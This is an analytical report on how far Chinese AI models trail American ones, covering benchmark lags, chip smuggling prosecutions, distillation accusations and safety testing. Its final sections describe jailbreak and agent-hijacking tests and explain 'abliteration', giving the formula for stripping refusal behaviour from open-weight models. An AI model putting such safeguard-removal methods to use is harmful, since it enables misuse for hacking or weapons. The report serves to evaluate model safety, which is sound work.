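A small difference in score can also change the measured delay by months. In Epoch AI's index of general ability, GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in early April 2026, scores 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scores 150.0. Two weeks after GLM-5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Because GPT-5 scores lower than that, Kimi K2.6 is compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and the delay falls to about five months. The 1.7-point difference that shortens the delay by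 about three months is much smaller than Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

Averaging over several months makes the result steadier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, did this for Epoch AI and found that the lag averaged four months from January to May. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

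Even an averaged delay doesn't show how far the frontier has moved since it passed the Chinese score. If the best US score jumped from 150 to 158 overnight and a Chinese model reached 151 the next day, the Chinese model would be seven points behind but only a day late. Something similar happened with hacking ability in 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched US models from four to seven months earlier. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen, and it warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

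The trend in the delay also depends on which model it starts from. In yaroslavvb's chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the delay falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months in 2026. But Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, only 130 days (about four months) behind. If the trend starts with R1, the US lead has shrunk much less.

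### Tests that developers have not seen

Different methods can give very different estimates of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about two months behind based on DeepSeek's own published results, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, put it eight months behind.

CAISI (2026) ran nine tests in five fields, and chose them before seeing any results. These are six of them:

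| Test | Availability | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% |
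| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. The eight-month estimate is based on DeepSeek's score being close to that of GPT-5, from August 2025.

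A model's score on a public test can overstate its ability if the questions or close variants were in its training data. Developers also choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on nine public ones.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model did worst on the hacking challenges, which are public. It may simply be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks than at exam questions. UK AISI's results fit that explanation. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on carrying out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few networks.

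Independent testers may also underestimate a model they don't know well. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai. An error of that size seems too small to explain a 34-point gap on PortBench. The private tests are probably more accurate measures of how models handle difficult work, which is what Anthropic's argument depends on.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller delay. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between those of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek's model.

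*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), the latest government evaluation of a Kimi model, found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best US models at hacking but did not give the gap in months. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest US models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it completed the attack once in ten tries.

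According to the Axios headline, Kimi K3 had erased America's lead. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind and probably six. He thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because Moonshot had run the benchmarks at maximum effort.

The main estimates from 2026, with the most recent first, are:

| Source | Date | What it measures | Delay |
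|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General ability, public models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
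| Edwards and Emberson | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

### Open-weight, Chinese and unreleased models

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The difference hasn't mattered much in 2026, because the best open-weight models have been Chinese. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, about twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Epoch AI's data from May, Alibaba's closed model Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open-weight model.

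Anthropic writes that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed. If this continues, estimates based on open weights will make China look further behind than it is. But the measured delay would shrink without any Chinese progress if an American company took the lead in open weights.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April but released no comparable model to the public until Fable 5 in June, so an index of public models records this advance about two months late. In CAISI's test on the Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for the best public model in the comparison and 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell which side is holding back more. If American companies delay releases for safety reasons, the gap between public models will narrow even if the gap between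 the labs' best models doesn't.

### Why a month covers more when progress is faster

A lead in months is a lead in time, and how much ability it represents depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, and found that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lead of L months then means that the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/5.5) times as long. For the measured lead of 4.4 months, that is 1.74 times. If progress sped up so that the length doubled every three months, the same leads would be worth much more:

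| Lead | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 1.7 times as long | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 16 times |
| 24 months | 21 times | 256 times |

The lead can therefore shrink in months while growing in ability. If ability doubles every seven months, an eight-month lead is a ratio of 2.2, but if it doubles every four months, a five-month lead is a ratio of 2.4. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, which he thought was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

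Whether the lead is better measured in time or in ability depends on what it is for. A hospital that has to repair its software before hackers get better tools needs time, and its technicians won't work faster as AI improves unless they use it themselves. That time is already short. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. For military planning or automating research, the difference in ability may matter more. In Anthropic's wide-lead scenario, democracies gain both "breathing room" and an overwhelming advantage. If progress accelerates as Anthropic expects, a six-month lead in 2028 could provide much of the advantage but little breathing room.

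### Is a 12–24 month lead in sight?

None of these estimates reaches 12 months. The highest, from the private benchmarks on LessWrong, is 8–10 months. The estimates show no clear upward trend either. UK AISI measured a delay of 6–10 months for models from most of 2025 and 4–7 months for the latest ones. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is higher than the four months CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in July, but Epoch AI and CAISI used different tests.

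Mozilla, by contrast, found that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. That extrapolation is fragile, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Labs that learn partly by copying should also find it harder to keep up that pace as they approach the frontier. Still, Chinese labs have kept up while the gap in new chip production widened, which weakens Anthropic's argument unless the loopholes and distillation made up the difference.

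The lead grows only if Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones. Suppose Chinese models are really seven months behind at the end of 2026. They would be 12 months behind at the end of 2028, the low end of Anthropic's range, if Chinese labs made 19 months' worth of American progress in the 24 months between. That is 79% of the American pace, a moderate slowdown relative to the US. They would be 24 months behind, the high end, if the labs made only seven months' worth, or 29% of the American pace, which is close to a stall.

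If the delay were on course to reach 12 months, it would be about nine and a half months at the end of 2027. A convincing trend would show up on unpublished tests, over several releases and for more than one Chinese lab, because a single model can change the delay by months. One early hint of a slowdown is a November EconoTimes report that limits on computing power could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more, and could push Z.ai's next model into 2027. If no Chinese lab improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro until October 2027, the best Chinese model would by then be almost 14 months behind. But the report is a prediction about release schedules, and a single Chinese lab could close the gap again.

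Mythos Preview provides an earlier test. In Anthropic's good scenario, China takes a year or more to match an advance of that size. If no Chinese model equals Mythos Preview on unpublished hacking tests by April 2027, the US will have held a 12-month lead in the field that Anthropic uses as its main example. Epoch AI's October estimate suggests that China will match Mythos Preview close to that date or sooner, since counting back six to seven months from October gives March or April 2026, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

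## Case reports of chip smuggling, offshore computing and distillation

Chinese labs stayed within months of the frontier in 2026 even as American companies pulled further ahead in chip production. Anthropic blames distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, and its 2028 paper cites a handful of incidents as evidence. These incidents vary greatly in how well they are documented. The Supermicro smuggling case has led to a guilty plea, while the claim about DeepSeek's chips rests on officials' statements and press reports. Alibaba and ByteDance may not have broken any law by training models in Southeast Asia.

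### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, then sent them on to China without a license.

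Anthropic writes that prosecutors charged the three with "diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers". The Justice Department, however, gave $2.5 billion as the total the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. It alleged that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only amount it gave was at least $510 million, for shipments over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October. UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* lists four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, and gives a sentencing date of September 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved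 from November 2026 to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that restricted servers reached China, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew or how much of the $2.5 billion went there.

If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips and $510 million about 13,000. The indictment covers H100s, H200s and the newer B200s, which have about 2.3 times the processing power of an H100. The $2.5 billion would therefore buy the equivalent of 62,500 to 144,000 H100s, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

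The Justice Department didn't name a Chinese buyer in its announcement. This is a serious gap for Anthropic's argument, because servers that went to universities or small cloud companies would do little to keep DeepSeek or Moonshot near the frontier. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* mentions that four universities with ties to the Chinese army had obtained restricted Supermicro servers, but doesn't connect them to this scheme.

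Other cases are at earlier stages. A week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related firms on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The department cited a risk that the firms would divert chips, a much lower standard than proof that they had. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025. Its police found too little evidence that the company's former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong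 said Singapore does not have full information on where the chips ended up.

### DeepSeek and the banned chips

Anthropic cites "US government and media reports" that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips that are banned from sale to China. In early 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that DeepSeek had evaded export controls to build an earlier model, R1, according to the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Around the same time Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but the government did not. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the servers had gone to Malaysia and that "we do not know for certain" whether they stayed there, according to Lok's *Servers used in Singapore fraud case may contain Nvidia chips,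 minister says*.

The claim about the latest model was still an allegation in late 2026. The phrase "banned from sale" is also ambiguous. It could cover chips that a Chinese lab bought before the ban, as Chinese companies legally bought H800s until October 2023, chips it rents in another country, or chips it got from smugglers. Most readers would take the phrase to mean smuggling, which is the only one of the three that clearly breaks the export rules.

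DeepSeek optimized V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but a model can run on different hardware than it was trained on, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei's chips failed. DeepSeek therefore probably used Nvidia chips for the first and largest stage of training. It is unknown which Nvidia chips it used or how it got them. B200s inside China would be the clearest sign of smuggling, because they came out after the 2023 rules and no Chinese company could ever have bought them legally.

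### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. American export law doesn't cover remote access, so the law doesn't stop a team in Beijing from training a model on a server in Malaysia.

Anthropic groups this with smuggling under "illicit and evasive compute access", although it also says that current controls do not cover it. A bigger enforcement budget would help catch smugglers but would not stop lawful rentals. Because nobody has to prove a crime, the main uncertainty is scale. Anthropic doesn't say how many chips the two companies rent or how much of their training takes place abroad.

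The American government's own policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that these two companies must not have such chips. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department has licensed both, among others, to buy H200s for use inside China. A defender of Anthropic's position could reply that the H200 is weaker than the best chips available for rent. Renting may also be more useful than smuggling for training a large model, because a data center abroad can openly connect thousands of chips and get the manufacturer's help when they fail.

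The remote-access gap was still open in September 2026, when NDTV reported that a bill to address it was pending in Congress and that the Commerce Department was examining the problem. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that closing the gap would mean monitoring data centers in several countries, including Japan, and would be "a matter of degrees and effort". The US government also has to consider how China might retaliate, since China can restrict the supply of rare earths that American weapons makers need.

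### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To distill a teacher, a developer collects its answers to many prompts and trains the student to find those answers likely. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

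L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, but once training has raised that probability to 90%, it adds only 0.11. After training on many thousands of answers, the student picks up some of the teacher's habits, such as how it breaks up a problem and when it checks its work.

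A company that distills its own model can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher rated one continuation at 60% and another at 35%, the student learns that both are reasonable. An outsider who has only the text sees only the continuation the teacher wrote, so needs more examples to learn the same thing.

The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way. Grading can improve a student more than imitation can, because a model may give a high score to a good answer that it would not have produced itself. But it requires more computing power, since the student has to write the answers first.

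Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, the code that trained it or the experience of running a huge cluster of chips. It also works best on a student that is already capable, so a lab must build a good model of its own before Claude's answers are much use. A skill transfers only if the prompts call for it, so a student that has copied a million coding answers may still be poor at biology. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of the American models.

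Distillation may help explain why CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro much closer to American models on exam questions than on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on another model's answers should do best on problems that resemble its training examples. But a model that had seen the public tests during training would show a similar pattern, so the scores can't show that distillation was the cause.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

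On 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts violated its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. Most of the prompts concerned coding, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the labs "with high confidence", using technical records of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the lab had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch.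 The labs could rebut claims this specific, but outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying records.

Other companies reported the same practice. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini. Like Anthropic, both companies compete with the Chinese labs and would benefit from restrictions on them. Anthropic's Chinese sources have less reason to exaggerate. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation a "back door" on which the labs' business depends, and a former ByteDance researcher said that labs use it to avoid building their own supply of training data.

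#### How much text 16 million exchanges could yield

Anthropic doesn't give the length of a typical exchange, so estimating the amount of training text requires assuming one. If an average exchange yields 2,000 usable tokens, or about 1,500 words, 16 million exchanges yield 32 billion tokens. The total would be 8 billion with short answers of 500 tokens and 160 billion with long coding sessions of 10,000 tokens. Discarding duplicates and bad answers would reduce all three totals. The table applies the 2,000-token assumption to each lab and adds a later figure for Moonshot from Anthropic's September report.

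| Lab | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Training text at 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 7 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 26 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026, for May to July | Over 23 million | 46 billion |

Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion tokens, about a thousand times the middle estimate of 32 billion, so the exchanges couldn't replace the initial training of a large model. They are more than enough for the later stage, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which can take as few as 1,000 examples. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could make a difference there. But DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, so Anthropic's own numbers provide little support for the idea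 that copying Claude explains DeepSeek's position.

Training on this much text takes little computing power. For a model that uses 48 billion parameters per token, as LongCat does, 32 billion tokens require 6 × 48 billion × 32 billion, or about 9 × 10²¹ operations. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish in under three days. Anthropic's argument that tighter chip controls would reduce distillation is plausible for grading and for building the student model, but much less plausible for the copying itself, because any lab able to train a competitive model would have more than enough computing power for it.

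### The September 2026 accusations and the replies

More accusations followed over the summer. In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). A joint report by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of having "extracted billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

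The agencies claim, among other things, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and Kimi K3 was out by July. If the claim is right, the data could have improved Kimi K3 in its last weeks of training, but Moonshot must have built most of the model before then.

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, soon after the agencies' report. It described campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that all of the campaigns targeted models on general release rather than Mythos. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from 5,380 accounts in ten days, and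 believes that Moonshot also used the answers for training.

If this is true, it makes Chinese models harder to evaluate. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that period could have been unknowingly testing Claude. Testers who download a model's weights and run it themselves avoid the problem.

Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation and threatened countermeasures. In the remarks NDTV Profit quotes, the ministry didn't address the account numbers or the attribution. Anthropic's detailed account therefore has no equally detailed answer, though the companies' silence isn't an admission.

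Beijing may have its own reasons to discourage the practice. Anthropic says that one Kimi user's request that reached Claude contained video from cameras outside Chinese military facilities. NDTV quotes a Shanghai lawyer, Lyu Yizhou, who wrote that data leaks through foreign AI services were attracting Chinese regulators' attention.

### NSTM-4 and the American response

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal departments a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, on the "adversarial distillation" of American AI models. AP (2026) reports that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He said the administration would work with American AI companies to identify the campaigns, and MeriTalk adds that the administration planned to share information with the companies. These plans are close to part of what Anthropic recommended in its 2028 paper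 three weeks later.

NSTM-4 was a limited deterrent. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that favors government action, argues that the memorandum needed specific ways to hold the responsible companies accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. In June a presidential memorandum directed senior officials, including the defense secretary, to work with companies to protect advanced models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026). But as of September the administration had not imposed sanctions or Entity List designations for distillation, although a House committee had approved a bill authorizing sanctions the day before NSTM-4 came out.

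The government's statements strengthen the case against the labs, since intelligence agencies have sources that companies lack. But they are not completely independent confirmation because, according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly supported the investigation behind the agencies' report.

### Where legitimate distillation ends

Anthropic calls distillation attacks "systematic industrial espionage", but it also asks Congress to clarify that they are illegal, which suggests that current law does not clearly prohibit them. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The fraudulent accounts plainly broke Anthropic's terms of service, but it is much less clear whether training on the answers is itself an offense.

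Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Ding cites in ChinAI, argues that language as broad as Anthropic's could hurt AI development in the United States. A university group that trains a small model on a large model's answers uses the same technique as MiniMax. A law against the technique would apply to both, while a law against obtaining access by fraud would not affect the university group. A law that punished any breach of an AI company's terms would let each company decide by contract which research is legal.

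Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument in a July letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods with unauthorized data collection, and to address unlawful extraction through targeted rules. The signatories have commercial interests too. Meta, for example, released an open-weight model the next month and said it had used distillation throughout training. Their proposal is still compatible with punishing the conduct Anthropic describes, because Anthropic defines an attack by its scale and its use of fraudulent accounts.

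Ding also doubts that Anthropic is "the right voice" to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. In both disputes, an AI company allegedly obtained other people's work improperly and trained on it. The similarity weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the 24,000 accounts existed or whether the copying helped Chinese labs.

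### How many months the two channels are worth

The cases leave little doubt that restricted chips reach China and that Chinese labs train on American models' answers. Anthropic's argument also depends on these channels explaining why Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, but the size of a criminal case or the number of fraudulent accounts can't show whether they do.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much chip smuggling shortens the American lead. They imply that each doubling of the US compute advantage adds 3.25 months. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute. Removing them all would multiply the American advantage by 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, and lengthen the lead by about two months. Epoch AI's full range for smuggling gives one to four months. The same method gives only about five to eleven days for the Supermicro servers,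 even if all $2.5 billion worth reached China.

That calculation assumes the chips were spread evenly across the country. If a single lab had received all 62,500, the effect could be far greater, since Meituan trained LongCat on a little over 50,000 Chinese chips. Who bought the servers therefore matters more than their value, but the Justice Department's announcement does not identify the buyers. The calculation also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could be worth more than the smuggled ones.

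Distillation is harder to convert into time because a lab without Claude's answers would find something else to train on. It could pay people to write examples, use a larger model of its own or wait for an open-weight model to improve. The benefit is the time Claude saves compared with the best of these alternatives, which Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges don't cover. IFP estimated 6.5 months by comparing the actual lead with the lead that compute alone would predict, so its figure could include anything else that helps Chinese labs catch up.

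Researchers could narrow this down by training two copies of the same model, one on Claude's answers and the other on the best substitute, and comparing the results. Anthropic is well placed to do this. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company has seen improvements from distilling its own models, but he gave no figures.

Anthropic's new defenses may provide another test. Its early evidence suggests they cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation advances Chinese models by about half a year and the defenses hold, the next Chinese models should lose ground in coding and tool use, the skills the labs targeted most, and much less in skills they didn't target. If they lose ground equally in all skills, a chip shortage is the more likely cause.

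## Safety tests of Chinese and American models

Anthropic argues that China's progress is dangerous partly because Chinese labs take fewer safety precautions than American ones. As evidence, it cites a jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model, an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a count of the Chinese labs that publish safety results. The DeepSeek test and the count date from 2025, and Moonshot has since released several successors to Kimi K2.5.

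### The 94% and 8% figures

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

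NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but chance probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Even with 30 requests per model, the margin of error on each percentage would be about 10 points.

The choice of jailbreak is a more serious limitation. American labs had probably trained their models to resist a well-known technique, so the test mainly shows whether a developer had dealt with known attacks, while determined attackers look for new ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system the institute tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. A success rate as low as 8% per try could explain that, since ten independent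 tries at that rate would succeed at least once 57% of the time.

DeepSeek also isn't typical of Chinese labs. In its own technical papers, it reports a jailbreak rate up to three times those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* But the China Media Project's researchers got dangerous instructions from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

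### Tests of newer Chinese models

Anthropic writes that the pattern continued in 2026. It cites an independent assessment, published in April, in which Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic doesn't name the assessors or give percentages or the number of requests, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

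CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is more informative. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. It tried the requests first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. This is better than using one technique for every model, because developers may have blocked different jailbreaks. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied. CAISI separately measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, since an answer can appear to comply without being useful.

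| Risk | What CAISI did | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 requests, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most of them, even with the best jailbreak |
| Building working attacks | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each, without an openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Measured compliance and detail, but not accuracy | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
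| Hijacking an agent through emails, calendar entries or documents | Tried 31 public attacks, then searched for new ones | Resisted all the public attacks; resisted new ones better than other open-weight models but less well than American closed ones |

GLM-5.2 therefore resisted jailbreaks far better than the 2025 DeepSeek result would suggest. In hacking and biology, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But while it refused hacking requests that announced a malicious purpose, it helped build attacks when the request didn't mention one, so criminals can get help by leaving out their purpose. A developer can't solve this by refusing all such work, because security teams also build attacks to find out which flaws are serious.

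In a joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. The evaluation did not compare K3's refusals with those of American models, because the evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities.

In July, the security company Mindgard also jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard didn't establish whether the information would work, and Mint's account includes no American models. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings, and it seems to have tightened its safeguards since then. In October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI,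 ran the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense."

### Why safeguards on open-weight models can be removed

To prevent misuse, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights. They can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. The classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the refusal training.

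The person who downloads the model can then undo that training. One way is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is "abliteration", which works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. When a model refuses, its activations tend to shift in a characteristic direction. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model and r is that direction, scaled to length one, the user can replace h with

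h′ = h − (h · r)r

This removes only the part of h that points toward refusal, so the model keeps most of its knowledge but loses much of its tendency to refuse.

CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. GLM-5.2's refusals may stop someone who only types prompts, but they offer little protection against a skilled person who can run and alter the model. For that person, the model's capability matters much more than whether the original version complied with 8% or 94% of malicious requests.

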